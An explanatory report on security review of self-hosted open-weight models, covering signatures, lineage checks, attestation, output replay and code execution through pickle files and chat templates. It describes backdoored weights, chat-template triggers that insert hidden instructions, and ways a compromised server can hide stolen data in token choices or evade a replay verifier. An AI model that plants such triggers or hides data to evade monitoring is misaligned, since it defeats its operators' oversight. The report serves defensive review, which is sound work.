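# Security review of self-hosted AI models: what monitoring, isolation and inspection can and cannot verify

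## What a security review of a self-hosted model has to establish

An organisation runs a self-hosted AI model on hardware it controls, instead of sending requests to a company that runs the model for it. Most self-hosted models are open-weight, which means their developers have published the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model outputs, for anyone to download and run. Few developers also publish the training data or training code, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), so an organisation that downloads a model has little record of how it was made. In a security review, the organisation tries to find out whether the model, or the software around it, leaks data, runs code that nobody asked for, or behaves differently under some hidden condition.

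### Why organisations run models themselves

Organisations usually adopt open-weight models for lower cost, data privacy and greater control (Maor, 2026, *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*). Cost drew much of the attention in 2026. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consultancy Capgemini that they plan to use more open-weight models over the next year, and the bank Revolut reported a 90% fall in coding costs after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of traffic on the gateway of Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures measure demand for open-weight models,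 but they don't show how many organisations run one on their own machines, because a firm can also rent one from a hosting company.

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider can replace a hosted model at any time. A customer who has tested the old version on hundreds of internal cases then has to test again. Entrepreneur's opinion piece *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* lists this stability among the kinds of control that open weights give a business, along with control of its data, hosting and costs.

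Confidentiality is usually the deciding reason for hospitals to self-host a model. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* explains that most cloud services require a hospital to send patient data to outside servers, which may breach its own security policy or laws such as HIPAA, the US health-privacy act. Local models are a workable substitute, within limits. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes further training of Meta's LLaMA-3 on 14,479 physician letters inside a hospital's own infrastructure. The model learned the house style, including the signatures, while a LLaMA model without the extra training produced nothing usable on the related task of summarising cases. Local models do not have to be large. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports tests of six models, with 8 to 24 billion weights each, on French-language records from a Swiss hospital.

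An imaginary hospital group can serve as an example. It wants short summaries of patient letters but does not want the letters to leave the building. Its staff find a suitable model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts more than 3 million models. A large developer trained the original, a small company trained a copy further on medical text, and a volunteer compressed that copy to fit on a single graphics card. The hospital group downloads the volunteer's file and runs it on its own server. At first the model only summarizes letters. Some months later, the group connects it to two tools, a search over its patient records and a web search.

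### What arrives with the download

The weights are stored in one or more large files, which do nothing until a runtime, a program such as vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp, loads them into memory. The runtime turns input text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by the weights in layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. The runtime is ordinary software, with source code, authors, bugs and updates.

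A fine-tune is a copy of a model that someone has trained further on new examples, which changes some or all of its weights. The change can be benign, as with the physician letters, or it can remove a safeguard. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

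A quantised model is a copy of a model with its weights rounded to fewer digits. A model with 24 billion weights takes up about 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 12 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is why a hospital with one graphics card would want the smaller copy. Rounding changes nearly every number in the file, so the hospital's copy cannot match the original developer's file byte for byte, even if nobody has tampered with it.

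The record search and the web search both use tool calls. The model produces only text, so it cannot search anything itself. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, giving the tool's name and the search terms. The surrounding software reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model. What a model can do in the world therefore depends on which requests that software carries out.

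A reviewer can read the source code of the runtime and the tools, but cannot read a model's weights in the same way. In a conventional program, an instruction to send a file to a certain address appears somewhere in the code, where a reviewer can find it. In a neural network, knowledge is spread across countless weighted connections, as the industry group Coalition for Secure AI explains in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). A single weight of 0.0132 means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on all the numbers that the runtime multiplies and adds along with it, and these differ with every input. Reading the runtime's code does not reveal tampering with the weights either, because the same code runs both intact and altered models. The US National Security Agency and its partners wrote in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) that "models are software".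 That is a sound working rule for the files, the loader and the server, but not for the weights, which are data that no one can inspect line by line. Researchers can examine weights in other ways, but these give only statistical clues.

### The duties that pass from provider to user

With a hosted service, the provider patches the servers, filters inputs and outputs, watches for abuse and withdraws a faulty model. Cloud companies call the division of work between provider and customer shared responsibility. In a company's own data centre, Microsoft tells its customers, "you own the whole stack". Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that each step towards a hosted product hands the provider another layer, first the operating system and the runtime, then the whole application. The customer always remains responsible for its data and for who has access. Microsoft also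 advises organisations to start with ready-made hosted AI products because these demand the least expertise. It sells those products, but the division of labour it describes is not in dispute.

OpenAI made the same point about its own open models in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), writing that developers and enterprises may need extra safeguards to replicate the protections built into its hosted service. Microsoft and NVIDIA went further in a joint paper of October 2026, which Help Net Security summarises in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They noted that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while its performance stays the same. The hospital's file has gone through two of those three operations, and a good score on a summarising test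 would not show whether either one weakened its protections.

Developers also cannot reliably recall a model once users have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot reliably recall. The stability that makes a downloaded model attractive also means that a defect stays until the owner notices it. The owner has little legal recourse because developers almost always license open models "as is", without warranty, indemnity or any promise of support, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

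The NSA's guidance is for organisations in this position, running AI systems that somebody else developed. It recommends that they confirm the origin of every file, inspect an imported model in a separate development zone before it reaches the main network, run it inside a hardened container or virtual machine, and set the firewall to allow connections only to listed destinations. Once the model is in use, they should log its inputs and outputs, patch the software it runs on, repeat the full evaluation whenever they change versions, and keep a known good copy to fall back on. A large technology company has teams for each of these tasks, but in the hospital group they may all fall to the two people who look after the servers.

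### Four questions

The evidence those two people can gather bears on four questions. A control that provides good evidence on one may provide none on the others.

- Is this the file the publisher released? For the hospital there are three publishers to consider: the developer, the company that fine-tuned the model and the volunteer who compressed it. A matching checksum from the volunteer would prove that the file arrived intact, and nothing about what the volunteer put into it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise settling this question before testing behaviour.
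- Does any code run that should not? The code might come from the model's own package, from a library that the runtime depends on, or from an intruder who got in through a bug.
- Can data leave? An unexpected network connection is the obvious route. Others look like normal operation, such as an update check, a log file that a support contractor can open, or the search terms that go out to a web search engine.
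- Does the model behave differently under a hidden condition? Specialists call such planted behaviour a backdoor and the condition its trigger. A summariser could be accurate on every letter except those that mention a certain drug, or on every letter until a certain date.

These questions leave out many risks that matter in a hospital. Microsoft and NVIDIA sort the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 types, including bias and harmful content, and inaccuracy is a problem with any model. But inaccuracy also makes backdoors harder to find. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, the quality of notes from locally run models fell as the cases grew more complex. If a summariser sometimes omits an allergy from a difficult letter by mistake, staff will have trouble noticing when a backdoor makes it omit one.

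Much of the evidence on running code and outgoing data comes from watching system calls. A program on a Linux server has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact another machine, and each such request is a system call. A Linux facility called eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel to observe these requests. The kernel checks that the small program is safe, then runs it each time a chosen event occurs, such as any process trying to open a network connection. The resulting record shows which process made which request, and when. For the hospital, it would show the runtime reading a folder it has no need to read. It would not show that a summary had left out the penicillin allergy, because summarising is arithmetic in memory and on the graphics card, and the system calls are much the same whether or not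 the allergy is included.

### Three sources of harm

The same leak can have different causes, and the cause determines which control might catch it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, covers the causes under separate headings.

Malicious code in the package is the most familiar threat. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a user loads the file, and attackers have uploaded such files to popular sharing sites, where security checks failed to flag them. Libraries used with the model can also carry malicious code. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library so that installing it also installed a cryptocurrency miner. Such code has to run on the machine to do harm, so file scanners and system-call monitors have a chance to detect it.

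Software can be vulnerable without any bad intent from its publisher. The agencies point to critical vulnerabilities in several major AI frameworks, some of which let an attacker steal access tokens or remotely run commands on the server. Signature checks and malware scans don't catch these flaws, because the file is exactly what the publisher released and contains no malware. The remedies are patching and limiting what a compromised runtime can reach.

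A model can learn harmful behaviour in its weights, without any malicious code or bug in the software that runs it. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery trained a hidden trigger into a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which then handed over a project's credentials whenever the trigger appeared. The runtime and the tool that carried out the model's requests both worked as designed, so inspecting either would have found nothing wrong. On the hospital's server, without tools, the worst such a model could do is write a false or incomplete summary. With record search and web search, the same model could fetch a patient's file and put its contents into a web search query.

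### How often a check is right

Studies of scanners, monitors and backdoor tests report their results as two rates. The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that a check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a reviewer runs a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on 1,010 downloaded models, of which 10 contain a backdoor. It flags 9 of the 10 bad models and 50 of the 1,000 good ones. Only 9 of the 59 flagged models, about 15%, are bad, so a flag is a reason to look further but does not prove that a model has a backdoor. One of the 951 models that pass has a backdoor, so passing the check lowers the chance that a model is bad from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 950.

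Both of those last figures depend on the 10 bad models in the starting pool. If the pool had held 100, 10 would have gone undetected, and a model that passed would have had roughly a 1 in 96 chance of being bad. Nobody knows what share of the millions of models on sharing sites are bad, so the hospital cannot work out how safe a passing model is from the two rates alone. The detection rate also depends on which backdoors the researchers planted. A 90% rate against known designs does not carry over to an attacker who has read the study and built a backdoor to evade the check.

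## Checking that the model and the software are the ones declared

A reviewer can identify a downloaded file by its hash. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to build a second file with that hash. A tiny change in the input changes about half the bits. For example, in hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

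A hash helps only if the reviewer gets the correct value from a place an attacker cannot alter. If the publisher posts it on the download page, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who controls the download page but not the private key cannot produce a valid signature.

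### Hashing and signing a model

A model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words and word pieces). *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) recommends one signature for the whole folder, because with separate signatures the user would have to match up several files and checks, and the files could end up mismatched.

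The publisher hashes every file, splitting very large files into portions that can be hashed in parallel. It then lists the hashes in a manifest, puts the manifest into a standard form and signs it. The signature goes into a separate file beside the model, so the same method works for any model format. The user's software checks the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the two lists. Verification succeeds only if every entry matches.

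If someone changes one byte in the hospital group's 12-gigabyte weights file, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match, the manifest's signature check fails. Verification does not measure how much a change matters. Flipping the last bit of one of the 24 billion weights would make no visible difference to the summaries, but it would fail the check, as would swapping in a different model.

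Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, published by NVIDIA, describes how users can check a signature by installing an open-source tool, downloading the model and its signature, fetching NVIDIA's public certificate, and running one command. The tool comes from a public package index, where an attacker could offer an altered copy, so NVIDIA advises users to verify its hash too. Users also need to be sure that the certificate is NVIDIA's, because if they fetched the model, signature and certificate from one compromised source, the check would succeed on the attacker's file. An organisation can reduce that risk by obtaining the certificate once, through a separate route, and keeping its own copy.

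CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before the runtime loads it. A server may restart many times over several months, and anyone with write access to its disk could change the weights between restarts.

A valid signature also proves little if the user has no reason to trust the signer. CoSAI treats each signature as a claim by a named party. For example, identity A may claim that model X has a certain hash, that A built it from certain inputs by a certain process, or that it reached a certain score on a test. The user first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and only then relies on the claim. If A turns out to have lied, the signature shows who made the claim, and the user can stop trusting A. A signature does not make a claimed test score true, and CoSAI states explicitly that signing does not guarantee a model's performance,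 fairness or robustness.

### Where the chain breaks

Three parties worked on the hospital's file in turn, so a complete chain needs three signatures. The developer signs the original, the small company signs its fine-tune and refers to the signed original, and the volunteer signs the compressed copy and refers to the signed fine-tune. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and places it at the second of three maturity levels, above a plain signature on a single model. At the third level, publishers also sign structured details of how they made the model, and the user's systems automatically check those details against rules, for example to refuse models trained on unapproved data.

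Without a signature, the hospital can still record the file's hash on the day of the download and detect later changes, but it cannot tell whether the file was already wrong that day.

**Quantised copies.** The developer's signature does not carry over to a quantised (compressed) copy. One check is to quantise the signed original again and compare hashes. This fails by default with llama.cpp, which both quantises and runs models, because different machines can produce slightly different files even without tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that one compiler flag removed the differences on every platform tested, with negligible loss of quality. The change was still an open proposal in September 2026. The paper recommends making it the default and having whoever quantises a model sign a record of the inputs, including a hash of the original weights. Anyone could then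 rebuild the file and expect an exact match.

Once honest rebuilds agree, a reviewer can also compare only a sample of the weights. If an attacker altered m of N weights and the reviewer compares k chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered weight is at most e^(−km/N). Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, Help Net Security reports. In a model with 24 billion weights, a reviewer who compared about 23,000 would miss a change of that size at most 1% of the time. If the attacker altered only 1,000 weights, the reviewer would have to compare about 110 million for the same assurance. Hashing the whole rebuilt file avoids this problem, and the hospital would not need the volunteer if it compressed the company's fine-tune itself.

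**Merged models.** A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, so the result matches none of its parents. Anyone who has the signed parents and the recipe can easily repeat the arithmetic. Repeating a fine-tune is much harder, because it requires the training examples in their original order and similar hardware. For the medical fine-tune, the hospital has to rely on the company's claim about how it made the model.

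Signatures protect users well against a breached repository, but less well against a breached publisher. An intruder at a model-sharing site can swap the files but cannot sign them as the publisher, and CoSAI considers this risk completely eliminated for users who verify signatures. An intruder inside the publisher can steal the signing key or alter the model before the publisher signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, customers installed malicious updates that carried the vendor's valid signature. Short-lived certificates, such as those issued through Sigstore, leave a thief less time to use a stolen key, but they do not help if the publisher unknowingly signs an altered model. CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between.

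### Signatures and weakened cryptography

A signature also depends on the security of its cryptographic algorithm. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. A reviewer cannot tell from the statement whether a model's signature is affected unless the signature uses one of those standards.

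Neither CoSAI nor NVIDIA mentions post-quantum algorithms. The options they describe, such as company certificates, self-signed certificates and short-lived Sigstore certificates, concern who holds a key and for how long, not which algorithm computes the signature. The reviewer can find the key type in the publisher's certificate and ask when the publisher plans to change it.

If someone learns to forge signatures, the danger is in files that arrive afterwards. An organisation that has already verified a model can store its hash on a protected system and check the model against it, without relying on the publisher's signature again. This works as long as the hash function remains secure.

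### Comparing a model with known families

When signatures are missing, a reviewer can still check whether the weights resemble those of the declared parent. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit tests whether two models share an origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes its two stages. The kit first compares configuration data and classes the models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. If that comparison is ambiguous, it loads the weights and computes five measures of similarity.

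The simplest of the five is the cosine between corresponding sets of weights. For two lists of numbers a and b, it equals (a · b) / (|a| |b|): multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two lists. Identical lists give 1. Independently trained models give almost exactly 0, even when they have the same architecture, because training starts from different random numbers. The other four measures compare:

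- the geometry of the vectors that represent individual tokens,
- the sizes of those vectors,
- the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning, and
- the way the magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.

The kit combines them into a single score between 0 and 1, but leaves out the tokenizer because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit found 94.6% of the related pairs, missing three, and 98.1% of the matches it reported were correct, with one false match. It found every ordinary fine-tune and quantised copy. Help Net Security attributes the four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers with half the width.

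In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) treat the scores as evidence of a relationship, not as calibrated probabilities or proof of derivation. A score of 0.90 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that one model descends from the other. Proving derivation requires documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the actual training checkpoints, or an authoritative outside analysis.

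A study by Cisco and the company VAIL tested how much of a model's ancestry remains detectable after another company has trained it further and renamed it. NVIDIA's Nemotron models were a useful test because their documentation lists different parents: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, or weights that NVIDIA trained itself. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among its nearest neighbours in a catalogue. Cisco compared weights and took the 15 closest of 184 models, while VAIL compared responses to fixed inputs and took the 100 closest of 1,159.

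| Documented parent of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods ranked the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. The signal is modest for any single model, because about four in five neighbours of the Qwen-derived models were not Qwen models. Models built on NVIDIA's own weights also behaved more like Qwen than the average model in the catalogue did. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the resemblance without any shared weights, but Chang and colleagues did not trace the cause.

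For the hospital, a low score against the declared parent would suggest that the label is wrong. A high score would be little evidence against tampering, because the kit is built to recognise fine-tunes as relatives and would probably still match a backdoored copy of a Qwen model to Qwen. Altering 0.02% of the weights would barely change the cosine similarity. A match from the first stage is even weaker evidence, because it relies on configuration data, which anyone can edit.

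Lineage matters more after an incident. If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used parent model, an organisation needs to know which of its models descend from it, including those whose names don't show the connection. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which deliberately planted behaviour survived later training, so a model released under a new publisher's name could still have inherited a defect.

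### Provenance before behaviour

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint white paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA on October 16, 2026. The white paper advises organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" by using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file received is the one the publisher released, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". According to Help Net Security, an organisation that accepts a model without a signature should record its integrity as an open risk. Whoever decides whether to use the model then knows what is missing.

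The order matters because test results apply only to the file that was tested. If the volunteer uploads a corrected file under the same name after the hospital has spent two weeks testing summaries, the results may not apply to the model the hospital is running. Storing the file's hash with the test report shows which version the staff tested. The white paper also recommends that organisations keep watching for new variants of their models and for changes to the repositories that distribute them, which is easier with a list of hashes and parent models.

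A published safety score for the original developer's release would likewise not describe the hospital's file, which two other parties have changed since. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluations and training methods developed with Microsoft and others. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, now uses the two companies' list of risks in its safety index.

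### Attestation

A signature check covers the file on disk. It does not prove that the server loaded that file or that the checking tool is intact. An intruder with administrator rights could replace the tool with one that always reports success.

Attestation moves part of the check into hardware. Some processors can run software inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine and its administrator. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software placed in it and records the result. Software that starts later can add components to the record. If R is the current value of the record and x is the new component, the new value is H(R ‖ H(x)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that starts later cannot erase the record of what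 loaded before it.

To check the machine, a second computer sends it a fresh random number. The processor signs that number and the recorded values with a key that traces back to the chip manufacturer. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The second computer then compares the values with those the approved software should produce.

An attestation record includes only the components that were measured. If the startup software hashes the operating system and the runtime but not the weights, the attestation provides no evidence about the weights. If the model runs on a graphics card, the card also needs its own protected mode and attestation, because the calculations happen outside the main processor.

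The hospital would then have to trust the chip manufacturer, which designed the environment and controls the keys, and whoever supplied the list of expected values. It would also have to trust that nobody with physical access to the server has found a way around the protection. Attestation is most useful to a customer renting a machine from a cloud company, because it reduces how much the customer must trust the company's staff. A hospital that administers its own server gains less, mainly protection against an intruder or a rogue administrator. Attestation also establishes only which runtime is running, so an approved runtime with a security flaw would still pass.

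Attestation of model weights is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to approved machines. The standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it does not yet show that the protection works on actual hardware.

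### Replaying a sample of the outputs

Another way to check a running server is to repeat some of its work on a second server. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the runtime uses a random number to pick one. Suppose a summary has reached the words "the patient is", and the model gives 60% to "stable", 30% to "improving" and 10% to "worse". One common method places these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. A random number of 0.72 falls in the stretch from 0.6 to 0.9, so the runtime writes "improving". The random numbers come from a starting value called the seed. A second server with the same model, text and seed will draw 0.72 again and should choose the same word.

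*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to catch an intruder who has taken over the server and wants to smuggle out the weights. The intruder can hide data in ordinary replies by choosing particular words, such as "stable" for a 0 and "worse" for a 1. Readers would notice nothing odd, but the choices would no longer match the random numbers.

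In one design, a gateway logs every request, reply and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample and runs each request and reply in full through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This shows which token the model should have produced at every position, and is much faster than generating the reply again. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

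Honest servers do not always produce identical results. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order on a graphics card can change with the workload. In the example, the boundary between "stable" and "improving" might shift from 0.6 to 0.6001, which changes the word only when the random number falls almost exactly on the boundary. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and about 5% of the points in the texts had more than one continuation. On their own machine, with a Llama model and the vLLM runtime, only 0.2% did. Organisations that host their own models have an advantage here because they control the hardware and the workload.

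The verifier estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and ordinary rounding differences, and flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold set on normal traffic. An intruder who wants to escape notice can choose only among the tokens the verifier would accept. A position with n acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ n bits of hidden data, so two acceptable tokens allow one bit and a single acceptable token allows none. Adding up these limits over a reply gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever the hiding method. A free choice from the whole vocabulary would carry about 16 bits per position.

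A second test tightens the limit. If a token looks unlikely given the seed but is among the model's few most probable predictions, the verifier marks it as suspicious. With a cut-off of eight predictions, such a token can carry at most 3 bits. The verifier marks an unlikely token outside that group as dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all open-weight, with 3 billion to about 30 billion weights. They generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked channel could carry, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold.

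The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for that result below 10⁻², or one ordinary token in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. At one in 100, a 500-token reply would contain about five false alarms, and a small team could probably not investigate every alarm. At one in 10,000, only about one such reply in 20 would contain any.

The paper's main example also has a units problem. It describes a 1-terabyte model on a server that sends out "1000Gb" a day, and says that the time needed to steal the model would rise from about one day to more than 200 days. Gb normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so an unchecked theft would take eight days. The stated result works only if "1000Gb" means 1,000 gigabytes, and another calculation in the paper does assume 1 terabyte a day. A leak of 0.5% would then be 5 gigabytes a day, and stealing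 the whole model would take 200 days.

The limit is effective because weights are so large, but it protects small secrets much less. At a leak rate of 0.5%, a 2-kilobyte patient record would leak in 400 kilobytes of text, roughly 200 summaries of ordinary length. The hospital needs to protect its records, not its weights, which are public.

The result also assumes that the verification server and the logs are intact, that the intruder cannot predict which replies the server will check, and that every outgoing message answers a logged request. The intruder must not control the seeds either, since someone who can try many seeds can pick one whose output carries a hidden message while every token looks normal. The proof does not cover side channels, such as data hidden in the timing of replies.

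The same technique can reveal that a server is running the wrong model, which may be more useful to the hospital. *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compared output tokens with those of a trusted copy and needed at most 300 tokens to detect a model secretly compressed to 4 bits. The test had a better than 99.9% chance of ranking a random compressed case as more suspicious than a random honest one. A variant that also compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. The hospital would need a trusted copy of exactly the model it means to run, because its own compressed file would be flagged if compared with the original.

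Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted copy, because they let a server prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without anyone having to repeat it. But for models the size of Meta's LLaMA-2, producing such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, according to Rinberg and colleagues, which is too slow for daily use.

Either method can show only that the server ran the declared model faithfully. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme does not defend against a model that is intended to leak. If the small company trained a hidden trigger into its medical fine-tune, the trusted copy contains the same trigger and produces the same words from the same seed, so the verifier flags nothing. The company's signature on the file would also be valid, because the file is the one it released.

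## Code hidden in model files

Opening a model file can run a program on the server, even if the file has a valid signature. Whether this can happen depends mainly on the file's format. Some formats hold only numbers, while others hold instructions for Python, the programming language of most AI software. A reviewer checking for unwanted code can start with the file's format.

### How loading a file can run code

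Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Most instructions only place a number, a piece of text or a list in working memory. One kind imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values that earlier instructions prepared.

To restore a 2-by-2 block of weights, for example, a pickle file names the function that builds such blocks, supplies the dimensions and the four numbers, and calls the function. The format does not limit which function a file may name, so an attacker can name one that runs an operating-system command. The command runs before the model produces any output, with all the permissions of the account that loads the model. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues,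 2025) lists what others have since found in pickle models on Hugging Face, including code that steals credentials and code that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's machine.

Pickle is still used because it can save almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the leading library for building models, relies on it. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained pickle files, and 21% offered the model only in that format. Large developers now release most language models in safer formats, but people who fine-tune those models sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. The hospital group could find such a file beside its medical fine-tune, and can delete it without opening it because the model runs without the training settings.

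### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released SafeTensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A SafeTensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the raw numbers. A program that reads the file copies these numbers into memory and doesn't need to call any function named in the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes a trade-off: developers can't save the model's architecture or any custom behaviour in the file. Many leading models now use SafeTensors by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025).

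Quantised models usually come as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp reads. GGUF also stores weights as plain data, but the same file holds other things, such as the tokenizer and the architecture settings. The volunteer's compressed copy would probably be a GGUF file. Neither format has an instruction that calls an arbitrary function, which removes the main danger of pickle, but three other dangers remain.

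SafeTensors can't describe a new architecture, so a publisher who invents one has to include Python code in the model's repository that defines how to use the weights. The widely used Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The code then runs with the same rights as any other program the user starts.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The study also reviewed hundreds of developers' discussions and found that many people misunderstood the option that lets this code run. Some thought it only let the library read a model's descriptive data.

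Scanners for model files don't help much here. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of the tools that check uploads to Hugging Face, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because these tools mainly inspect the model files themselves. General-purpose code checkers did report problems, but most were trivial. The checker Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and 78% of its findings concerned a common and usually harmless Python statement. Someone therefore has to read the code, which, unlike the weights, is readable. The reviewer can then pin the exact version so that later changes by the publisher don't reach the server. The simplest policy for the hospital is to choose a model that the library supports without the option.

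**Chat templates.** A chat model needs its input in a particular layout, with markers that separate the user's words from the operator's instructions. The chat template is a small program, usually written in the Jinja2 language, that produces this layout. GGUF files contain the template alongside the weights, and the runtime executes it on every request.

A badly built runtime can let the template do more than arrange text. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, published an advisory about SGLang, a program for serving models. SGLang rendered templates without a sandbox to isolate them from the rest of the system. A template in a malicious GGUF file could therefore run any Python code on the server once a request reached a particular function. The Hacker News (2026) credits the researcher Stuart Beck with the discovery.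 The Python version of llama.cpp had a similar flaw in 2024, which its developers fixed by restricting what templates could do.

A template can also cause harm inside a perfect sandbox. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the models' weights unchanged but added a few lines to their chat templates. These lines inserted a hidden instruction into the model's input whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared and did not measurably change when it was absent. The researchers uploaded the altered files to Hugging Face, whose scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and dangerous instructions, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt contains neither.

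This kind of backdoor is far easier to find than one in the weights, because the template is text. The reviewer extracts it from the GGUF file and compares it line by line with the template in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. They consider the comparison impractical as an automatic check across a whole platform, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and every change would raise an alarm. The hospital has only one template to compare, so its two server staff could read every difference. They should distrust any line that tests for particular words in a user's message, and any encoded text they can't read.

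The code that reads a model file can have bugs that a deliberately malformed file can exploit. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) counts six published memory-corruption flaws in model parsing, some in formats regarded as safe. In one, the GGUF reader in the library behind llama.cpp tried to use memory for a name even after failing to allocate it.

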